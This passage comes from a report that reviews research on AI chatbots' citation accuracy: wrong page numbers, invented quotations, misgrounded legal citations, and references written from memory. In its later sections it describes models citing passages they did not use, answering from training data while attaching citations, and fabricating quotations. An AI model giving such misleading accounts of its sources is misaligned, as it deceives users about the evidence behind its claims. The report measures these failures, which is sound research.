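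These problems lowered the scores of four search programs that rank pages. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for pages that repeated the evidence, the share of questions for which the top-ranked page was right rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. Errors in the answer key's page numbers had lowered the scores by another 5 to 10 points. The effect on a chatbot's citations could be larger or smaller, since a chatbot can cite several pages.

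An incomplete key can also change how systems rank. In a related test, where systems cited passages and images instead of pages, Yuan and colleagues re-ranked the systems after giving credit for repeated evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, while a small Qwen model trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited many passages, because they were more likely to include the one in the key.

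Sometimes an answer key lists the wrong page because the file has changed. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested a document search system on 24 questions about five public documents. A second person looked up the answers without seeing the pages recorded in the key. For four of the five documents, the recorded pages didn't match the files.

One question asked how the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines personal data. The answer key listed page 33, which was about assessing the risks of data processing, but the definition was on page 3 of the PDF. For a question about a United Nations procurement manual, the key listed page 45, but the answer was on page 62.

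Chong thinks someone probably replaced the PDFs with newer editions after the original page numbers were recorded, but couldn't confirm it. The procurement manual contains a note about a 2024 revision, which supports this explanation. The GDPR may be a similar case. The law begins with 173 introductory paragraphs called recitals, so the definition appears many pages later in editions that include them.

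In Chong's original results, a search method that used tables of contents seemed to find a relevant page for only 5 of the 24 questions. Correcting the pages in the key raised that to 15, with no change to the system. Chong had also concluded that the method didn't work at all for three types of question, but the corrected key showed that it had found a relevant page for every question of one of those types.

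CiteVQA could develop the same problem. Ma and colleagues distribute links to the PDFs, not the files, and Zhao and colleagues used only 1,175 of the 1,897 questions because they needed PDFs that were still accessible. If a website replaces a PDF with a new edition at the same address, anyone who downloads it will be comparing its pages with an answer key made for the old one. Chong avoided this by publishing the exact files.

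### Newer models

No one seems to have published a test of page citations by models released since September 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Yuan and colleagues tested whether GPT-6.1 Sol could still answer a question after they had hidden the evidence, and Chong used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to grade answers, but neither study measured how often these models cite the wrong page.

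Results for older models give only a rough idea of what to expect from newer ones. In CiteVQA, page recall rose from 69.3 percent with GPT-5.2 to 83.4 percent with GPT-5.4. It fell slightly from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 90.3 to 87.9 percent, but far more of the newer model's good answers came with evidence that supported them, and the strict score rose from 47.0 to 76.0.

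## How often do chatbots misname the source or invent the quotation?

A reader given the wrong page number can still search the right document, but if the chatbot names the wrong document or invents a quotation, there may be nothing to find. In a test published in August 2026, models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI invented fewer than 1 in 100 of the quotations they attributed to supplied articles. Chatbots seem more likely to overstate what a document shows, present someone's opinion as fact, or choose a real quotation that supports only part of the claim.

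### A newsroom test with 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on a collection like one a reporter might build, with 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of testimony in specific court cases. The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents uploaded, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

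One of the researchers then checked every sentence of the 40 answers. Twelve answers (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination.

| Tool | Tested | Answers | With a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | August 2025 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | July 2025 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. These figures must be swapped, since ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers, but the rate is 40 percent for both.

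Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its search and citations. That may be right, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. The tools also use different models and handle files differently, so the test can't isolate the effect of citations. Hagar and colleagues describe the results as directional.

The averages in the table imply about 36 hallucinations in total. Half were moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and five were "alarming". In one of those five, ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the document it cited. Several hallucinations included invented quotations, though the paper doesn't give the exact number.

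Most of the errors were overstated interpretations; the tools rarely invented people or figures. They described an article as "written for a general audience" or a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners" when nothing in the text supported the description. A reporter who checked only the names, dates and numbers would have missed these errors.

### Whose claim is it?

Hagar and colleagues also found that the tools dropped the names of the people who made a claim. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok, and the worries of someone quoted in a news article became the chatbot's own assertions. Sometimes a tool used a phrase such as "is seen as" without specifying who held that view.

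The same thing can happen with research that a document cites, such as the Norwegian experiment on page 220 of the breakfast article. If a chatbot quoted the sentence about the experiment exactly but credited the experiment to the article itself, software that only compares quotations with the file would not detect the error.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often chatbots credit a document with the findings of the works it cites. The newsroom study is the closest evidence, but it didn't count these errors separately.

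### Are the quotations real?

The worst result for uploaded files comes from an old test of Microsoft's Copilot, reported in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024, the researchers uploaded the data behind five published health studies and asked Copilot to identify the main themes and support each with quotations from participants. They then searched the data for every quotation, in full and in parts, and counted it as fabricated if they found nothing similar.

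On average, Copilot fabricated 57.5 percent of its quotations, altered the wording of 6.5 percent and reproduced 36 percent correctly. The fabrication rate varied greatly between datasets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 percentage points. Copilot also took most of its material from the first two or three pages, even though some datasets had more than 150.

The original researchers' papers quoted the data more accurately than Copilot did. On average, 79.1 percent of their quotations were correct and 14.8 percent were missing from the data. Some of the missing quotations may be genuine, because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews. That can't explain Copilot's missing quotations, because Jowsey and colleagues searched the same data they had uploaded.

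In November 2025, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) published a *Correction* that replaced the supporting table of quotations and the chart showing how accurate the quotations were. The *Correction* lists no changes to the figures in the article.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports a very different result from another researcher's AI analysis of data from one of the studies that Jowsey and colleagues had used. The researcher sampled 21 of its quotations and traced all of them to the data, although the system had shortened some with an ellipsis. The sample is too small to rule out a fabrication rate of around 10 percent, but it shows that the Copilot figure doesn't apply to every tool or way of working.

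A much larger test used newer models. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 questions about veterinary medicine, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support every claim with an excerpt from an article and give the article's identifier and line numbers. Software searched the cited article for each excerpt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the excerpts that didn't match.

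| Model | Excerpts | Exact, on the cited lines | Paraphrased | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,106 | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,983 | 88.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,478 | 80.2% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2,378 | 84.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,590 | 71.4% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2,118 | 41.5% | 23.3% | 14.5% |

The remaining excerpts had minor problems, such as an ellipsis, different formatting or the wrong line numbers. The models almost never cited an article that didn't exist. Mistral Small 4 did so most often, in 2.1 percent of its citations.

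The last column is approximate. Gemini, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the excerpts, and its labels matched human labels on 89 percent of a sample of 100. The column may also include some real sentences that a model credited to the wrong article, because the check covered only the article the model had cited.

GPT-5.4 gave about 52 excerpts per answer, so even a rate of 0.7 percent means about one invented excerpt for every three answers. Counting errors per excerpt is one reason these results look so much better than those of the newsroom study, which counted a whole answer as faulty if it contained a single error.

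A chatbot may also put quotation marks around a paraphrase. Even if the paraphrase is faithful to the article, a student who copies it into an essay as a quotation will misquote the author. A student who searches the PDF for the sentence won't find it, and may conclude that the chatbot made it up.

### A real quotation that doesn't support the claim

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether quotations supported the claims they accompanied. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections from four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for ellipses and small differences in formatting. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. These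 are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Quotations found in the cited section | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.2% |

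The second column covers only claims with at least one genuine quotation. Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations almost perfectly, but they fully supported fewer than two in five of its claims and partially supported nearly all the others.

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it gave supported the aspirin, the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks. A doctor who saw that the quotation was genuine could easily have assumed that it covered the timing too.

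The missing support was usually somewhere in the sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had the AI judge search those sections for more evidence, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. When support was missing, Claude had usually quoted too little text. Telling the models that the quotations must support every point helped most of them, but some support was still missing.

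Claude scored lower than GPT-5.4 partly because its sentences were often longer, which gave each quotation more to support. But Claude also scored lower on sentences of similar length. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 70 claims without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and their labels closely matched the judge's, which makes the low scores more credible.

The test conditions were favourable to the models. Zhang and colleagues generated the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers, and the models received clean text instead of a PDF. Invented or unsupported quotations may be more common when the file doesn't answer the question.

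### Choosing between several documents

When a student uploads several articles on school breakfasts, the chatbot also has to track which finding came from which article. Ma and colleagues included questions about several documents in their tests, but their page recall formula doesn't check whether a page number belongs to the right document. No published test seems to measure how often chatbots credit a claim to the wrong uploaded file.

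*Attributable by Construction* (2026) compares two systems that summarise several documents and cite the passages they used. Both systems received the correct content and only had to find its sources. For claims supported by at least two documents, an existing system called Attribute First found 38 percent of the sources, and the researchers' own system, CAMS, found 64 percent.

CAMS did better because it groups matching claims from different documents before it cites them. Without the grouping, it found only 31 percent of the sources. Citing the two most likely sources for every claim raised the figure to 57 percent, but only 55 percent of those citations were correct, compared with 75 percent for CAMS.

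A chatbot can cite one source correctly but leave out others that support the same claim. If three of the student's articles report higher attendance and the chatbot names only one, the student might write that a single study found the effect, which would make the evidence look weaker than it is.

A chatbot may also name a source when none of the available ones is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from US court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often add a short note in brackets stating its holding, which is what the earlier court decided. Demir removed the note and asked models to pick the right holding from five options or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

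The six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those 1,670 questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and OpenAI's much older GPT-4o mini most often. When the correct holding was available, each model wrongly answered "none" less than 8 percent of the time.

A model's confidence score can expose some of these errors, but only with a high cut-off. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, the confidence scores that GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, gave to its wrongly picked holdings averaged 91 percent. Treating every answer below 90 percent confidence as "none" reduced the wrong picks, though Demir notes that finding the right cut-off requires testing on questions with known answers. Demir used each model's lowest reasoning setting, so a chatbot that reasons for longer might do better. The task was also multiple choice, which may make a model more likely to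 pick an answer than an open question would.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers' tools have had more scrutiny than most because a false citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions. In the best-known test, published in 2025, Magesh, Surani and colleagues studied commercial tools that search legal sources before answering. Vendors had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. An earlier study of general-purpose models without such a search found rates of at least 58 percent.

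Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a real source that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can't detect a misgrounded answer by checking that the cited case exists.

Even a case that supports the claim may be the wrong one to cite. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should also account for the date, the jurisdiction and the stage of the proceedings. For example, a ruling from another state may support the point without binding the court hearing the case.

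The tools have changed since Magesh and colleagues tested them, and no later study seems to have repeated their measurement. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. LawNext (2025) reported that all four scored within four points of one another and were more accurate than a group of lawyers. But accuracy made up half of the overall score, and support from sources was only one of the other criteria, so the score doesn't show how many citations were misgrounded.

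*Who Checks the Citations?* (Demir, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent decline in invented or false legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Court records show that misgrounded citations also occur outside the laboratory. By October 19, 2026, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Demir reports that in 933 of the matters, or 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. These numbers aren't enough to calculate any tool's error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. They also exclude false citations that no one noticed.

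### References written without an upload

The highest error rates come from tests in which the model had no document to work from. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models descriptions of legal problems taken from 1,000 US court opinions and asked them to list from memory the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94 percent of the low-scoring answers on tasks of this kind named a specific case instead of admitting that the model didn't know. Chen and colleagues call this the misleading answer rate. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court hadn't cited it, so the rate isn't the share of invented cases. The instructions also told the models to list cases directly. Telling them to admit uncertainty reduced misleading answers but didn't make the citations more accurate.

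In 2025, researchers asked the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, for academic references in five areas of study. Of the 400 references they received, 26.5 percent were fully correct, 33.8 percent partly correct, and 39.8 percent wrong or fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek invented none, while Copilot, Perplexity and Claude invented the most.

In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, for references to support 144 claims. The models had no web access and produced 17,443 references. Software searched for each one in two large databases of academic papers and could confirm that the work existed for at most 47.5 percent of any model's references.

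The software could neither confirm nor rule out 36 to 61 percent of the references, depending on the model and instructions, so the other 52.5 percent were not necessarily fake. A manual check of 100 references suggested that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated. Restricting references to certain publication years made the results much worse, even though the references still looked properly formatted.

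*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references that combine real authors with titles they never wrote. A student who recognised one of the names might trust such a reference more than one with unfamiliar authors.

Web search reduces citation errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, to produce full references for 931 real papers from their titles and author names. The models got 83.6 percent of the individual details right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9 percent of the references were entirely correct.

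Many of the errors occurred together in the same references. Sometimes a model got the authors, title and journal all wrong because it had described a different paper. In other references, a single detail such as a page number was wrong. Each reference had eight or nine details to check, so if the errors had been spread evenly, only about a fifth to a quarter of the references would have been entirely correct.

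Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models relied heavily on knowledge from training even when they could search. Search engines may also have been slower to list the newest papers, which the researchers suggest is why accuracy was lower for AI papers from 2026 than for those from 2025.

### Why these rates don't apply to uploaded files

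A model that writes a reference from memory has to reproduce names and numbers that may have appeared only once in its training data, or never. When the student uploads the breakfast article, the model can copy the title and authors from the first page. So the eight-chatbot test, in which 39.8 percent of references were wrong or fabricated, can't tell us how often a chatbot will miscite an uploaded article. Kartáč and colleagues found far fewer invented quotations when the articles were available.

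A chatbot that quotes an uploaded file accurately may invent a reference when a student asks for further reading, because the file doesn't contain the answer. The accurate quotation and the invented reference can appear in the same reply, in the same format.

A single reference can mix details copied from the document with details from elsewhere. Suppose the first page of the breakfast article gives the title, authors and page range but not the volume number. If the student asks for a complete reference, the chatbot may copy the details on the page and fill in the volume number from training, or make one up. The student would see no sign that the volume number didn't come from the page.

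The risk is greater with a preprint. The file may lack the journal's volume and page numbers, but the model may have learned them from other works that cite the published version. A reference could then combine the preprint's title with the journal article's page range. Rao and Callison-Burch note that earlier studies found all the models tested were prone to errors in volume and page numbers. They also cite another study that found models were more accurate about papers with more citations, so a chatbot would probably make more errors when citing a little-known article on school breakfasts than a famous one.

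*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes how a model may also answer from its training and then cite a supplied document that contains some of the same words. In one example, a user asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The model answered three months and attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, but not to the length of the coma.

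Giving a model the paper's official record reduces these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references using records retrieved by a separate tool, which raised the share of entirely correct references from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. The tool may not have found a record for every paper, which could explain some of the remaining errors.

### A false title in a court filing

Anthropic submitted a false reference in a copyright case about song lyrics. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, cited an article in an expert declaration in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit* (2025) reports that a lawyer for Anthropic asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the wrong title and authors, Fortune (2025) reported, though the link, volume, page numbers and year were correct.

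The music publishers' lawyers noticed that the named authors had never worked together and asked the court to strike the whole declaration. Anthropic called the error "an honest citation mistake". Its lawyers had checked the citations by hand but missed the false title.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but considered it less serious than it had first appeared, because the article was real and the link worked. The court didn't say in its order whether Claude had read the article or had only its link and publication details.

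The judge struck one paragraph of the declaration and wrote that the error damaged the credibility of the rest. The declaration was meant to help settle a dispute over how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic had to hand over, and the loss of credibility counted against the company. Anthropic had proposed a sample with a 25 percent margin of error, and the publishers had proposed one with 5 percent. The court chose about 11.3 percent, which required Anthropic to produce 5 million pairs of prompts and replies.

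## What makes page citations go wrong?

A chatbot may cite the wrong page because it never received the right one, couldn't read it properly, or answered from its training and looked for a matching page afterwards. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the length of the file or the sharpness of the page images.

Most of these experiments measured only whether answers were correct. A model that can't find the attendance figure can't reliably cite its page either, so a drop in correct answers suggests that citations get worse too. Citation accuracy may fall by a very different amount, though, because models often give a good answer with the wrong evidence.

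There is direct evidence that citations get worse when image quality is poor and when a chatbot answers from knowledge it learned in training, although the researchers scored boxes or passages instead of page numbers. There is also some direct evidence that citations get worse when a search misses pages. The effect of a file's length on citations is only inferred from its effect on answers.

### Long files

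Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, tested the effect of length with LongDocURL, a set of 2,325 questions about 396 documents of 51 to 149 pages. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same documents in several forms and scored only the answers. These are the scores out of 100, by length of document:

| What the model received | 50–75 pages | 75–100 | 100–125 | 125–150 |
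|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PDF itself | 57.4 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Extracted text | 59.3 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| Images of five pages chosen by a search | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| Tools for searching the file and opening pages | 65.7 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 66.3 |

The score fell by 42.6 points from the shortest documents to the longest with the PDF itself, but by only 4 points with extracted text.

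Most of the larger fall came from failed requests. For this model, Anthropic's API limited each request to 100 pages and 32 megabytes. It shrank the page images of files somewhat over the limit and rejected files far over it. The share of requests that failed rose from 8 percent for the shortest documents to 68 percent for the longest, and each failure scored zero. On successful requests, the score fell from 62.4 to 46.7.

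On these figures, failed requests explain between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the fall in the score. The change in the failure rate would have lowered the score by about 37 points on its own. If only the score on successful requests had changed, the drop would have been about 14 points, which leaves 28 for the failures.

A failed request produces no answer, and so no wrong page number. The smaller drop in accuracy on successful requests matters more for citations, because the chatbot still replies as usual. But the long files that got through may have differed from the rejected ones in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

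Shrunken page images may explain some of the wrong citations. Claude's input averaged about 2,050 tokens a page for PDFs of 50 to 100 pages and about 1,540 for PDFs of 100 to 150. When Ak and colleagues sent only page images, the average fell from about 914 tokens to about 60, because several pages had to fit in one image.

They also split the documents of 100 pages or more into parts, asked each question about every part, and combined the answers. The parts were small enough to avoid the shrinking, but the score was 19.3, compared with 20.4 without splitting and 44.4 for documents under 100 pages. Ak and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from reading so many page images, not from the API's limit.

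That conclusion seems too strong. In the same study, Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, ran without the API's limit and read images of every page. Its score fell only from 59.8 on the shortest documents to 55.9 on the longest. Splitting may also have created new errors, since a question can depend on pages in different parts. The splitting test used only images, so it doesn't show whether dividing an ordinary PDF would help.

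The PDF itself is a good choice for shorter files. On MMLongBench-Doc, where most documents have 11 to 50 pages, Claude scored 52.2 with the PDF, 48.0 with the best extracted text and 47.7 with page images alone. The student's 27-page article is within that range.

These experiments didn't test whether models lose count of pages in long files. Miscounting seems more likely at the 112th page image than at the ninth, but that is a guess.

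### Pages the model never receives

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on finding the right page. Nine models answered 1,452 questions about PDFs, and people had marked the pages containing the evidence for each question. Each model was tested with only the evidence pages, with three pages chosen by a search, and with the whole document. An AI judge scored the answers but not the citations.

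| Model | Evidence pages only | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 74.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
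| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

Only the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra clearly did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages. Even these three scored 2.3 to 4.8 points lower with the whole document than with the evidence pages alone. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with the whole document and the retrieved pages, and the other five models did worse with the whole document.

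The three strongest models scored 5 to 8 points higher with the whole document for files of up to 100 pages, but only 1.6 to 3.5 points higher for longer files.

The whole-document condition differs from an ordinary upload because the model read files of more than eight pages in batches and then combined its findings. This procedure may have caused some of the loss, and a chatbot that receives all the pages at once might do better or worse. The overall differences also understate the effect on long files, because many questions are about single-page files, for which all three conditions supplied the same page.

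The models scored much lower when the search missed a page of evidence. Sourati and colleagues split the questions about longer files by whether the search had found all the evidence pages. When it had, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than when they were given just the evidence pages. When it had missed at least one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower.

The search also missed more pages in longer files. ColPali, a program that searches images of pages, ranked 88.2 percent of the evidence pages in its top three for documents of up to 20 pages, but 78.9 percent for documents of 101 to 300 pages. For a program that searched the text, the share fell from 76.5 to 53.0 percent. Evidence was also harder to find when it was spread over several pages. ColPali found 85.2 percent of the evidence pages for questions with evidence on one page and 70.0 percent for questions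 with evidence on two or more.

In the small *PageRecall* study, Claude Sonnet 5 rarely cited the right page when the search had left it out. Harder questions may explain some of this, since the search, rather than the researcher, determined which pages were missing. Citations improved when the researcher supplied the full papers, which is stronger evidence that missing pages had caused some of the wrong citations.

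### Extra pages and documents

Irrelevant pages can also cause errors even when the model has the right page. In the *VELD-QA* experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower with three retrieved pages than with the evidence pages alone, even when the search had found all the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower. Most questions had one evidence page, so the models usually received only two extra pages.

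In 87 percent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it, so a test that checked only the page number would have counted the citation as correct.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CiteVQA with four Qwen models and scored only the answers. They first gave the models just the evidence pages from a single document. In a second test, on questions that came with several documents, they kept only the document with the evidence.

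| Model | Full document | Evidence pages only | Several documents | Only the right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79.3 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.3 | 79.9 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.2 | 75.2 | 58.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

Removing the other documents raised answer scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points, more than the 2.0 to 5.3 points gained by removing the other pages. This comparison used the same questions both times, unlike those in CiteVQA's main results, so the extra documents must have caused the difference in answers. It is reasonable to infer that they also cause wrong citations, but Ma and colleagues didn't report citation scores for this experiment.

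Models misread pages, especially tables, even when they are given only the pages that contain the evidence. With only those pages, the nine models in the *VELD-QA* experiment averaged 28.9 percent on questions about tables in financial reports, compared with 74.3 percent for tables in academic and scientific documents. When Sourati and colleagues added typed copies of the financial tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's score rose from 27.7 to 68.5 percent, so the model had been misreading figures that were already in the page images.

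### Blurred page images

Ma and colleagues tested how image quality affects both answers and citations. They gave Qwen3-VL-235B the CiteVQA questions three times, each time with smaller page images.

| Pixels in each image | Answer score | Evidence boxes found | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (up to 1,024 × 1,024) | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5 |
| Half | 66.8 | 4.2% | 11.8 |
| A quarter | 53.5 | 1.6% | 5.3 |

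Halving the number of pixels in each image, which shortens each side by about 29 percent, cut the strict score almost in half. That score requires both a good answer and good evidence. The answer score fell by only 5.5 points, so a user who checked only the answers would have missed most of the decline.

The experiment shows that blurred images make this model's citations worse, but not how often it would cite the wrong page. A worse citation could still be on the right page with its box badly placed, and Ma and colleagues didn't report page recall for the smaller images. They also tested only one model, which cited poorly even at the standard size.

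Sharper page images help only up to a point. Ak and colleagues varied the size of the five retrieved page images they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, again scoring only answers. Claude scored 29.6 with the longest side limited to 512 pixels, 48.4 at 1,024 pixels and 50.1 at 2,048. It scored 50.8 at their standard setting of 144 dots per inch, and raising that to 216 brought no improvement. The number of tokens didn't rise either, which suggests the API had discarded the extra detail. Rescanning a faint or blurred article may help, but a very high resolution probably won't.

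### Answering first and finding a page later

A model can also answer from its training and then cite a passage that seems to match, which researchers call post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* uses this problem to distinguish correct citations, where the cited document supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model also used that document to produce the claim.

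Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents. One says that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that can already answer from its training might cite the first document without using it, so the citation would be correct but not faithful. It might also cite the second document because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

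The student's footnote only needs a correct citation, however the chatbot arrived at it. But a model that searches for a page to match its answer may cite one that only shares some words with that answer. If it learned in training that school breakfasts improve attendance, it could cite page 219, where the article only mentions the hope that they will.

To test for this, the researchers first had Cohere's Command R+ model answer questions with citations. They then took short phrases from the answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the questions again. A phrase on its own doesn't support a claim, so if the model cited one of these documents for the phrase, it was probably matching words.

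When the new answer repeated the same phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12 percent of the time if that document had been chosen at random, 57 percent if it was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it, and 55 percent if the first answer had cited it for something else.

In the paper's summary, this result becomes "up to 57%" of citations being unfaithful, but the figure applies only to documents the researchers had altered. A relevant document might also have supported the claim before they added the phrase, or the model might have cited it on a second attempt anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited.

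Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced this kind of test with an added control and found a much lower rate of unfaithful citations, roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, which does not reward a model for citing the page it used. None was more faithful than the model it came from, and one was slightly worse.

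### When the file contradicts the model's memory

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, identified answers from memory more directly. They replaced a fact in the supplied passages, usually a date, with a false one. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, while one that gave the original must have relied on its training, because the passages no longer contained it.

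Researchers tested six small open models on 800 questions each. Among the answers they could classify, the share that came from the model's memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 13.3 percent for the largest Qwen2.5 model. Three people reviewed a sample of that model's answers, and each agreed with the automatic classification about four times in five.

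The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory. All those citations were wrong, since no passage contained the date the model gave. The models cited about as often when their answers did come from the passages, so a reader couldn't have used the presence of a citation to tell which answers those were.

These percentages don't measure how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. A file and a model's memory usually agree on well-known facts, so a citation can be right even if the model answered from memory. Answering from memory becomes a problem when the two differ, for example when a user uploads a new edition of a manual or a preprint whose figures changed before publication.

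Models were also more likely to ignore an implausible date. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the real one, and in 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years away. If the breakfast article reported an unusually large effect, a chatbot might be more likely to replace the figure with a more plausible one. No one has tested this with the findings of a real article.

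A better response is to point out the conflict. The largest Qwen2.5 model did this in about a quarter of its answers, which gave both the date in the passage and the one the model had learned, and said the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did. This is encouraging for today's much larger chatbots, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test any.

### How a model picks what to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B attaches a citation. The researchers changed the signals in individual parts of the model and observed the effect on its citations. They found a group of parts responsible for citing, which relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the document.

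This would explain why Command R+ cited documents that contained only a phrase from its answer. It may also explain why chatbots often cite the wrong page on the right subject. In the breakfast article, nearly every page mentions attendance, so the word does little to identify page 224. But the evidence comes from one small model answering short factual questions, and larger models may use better cues.

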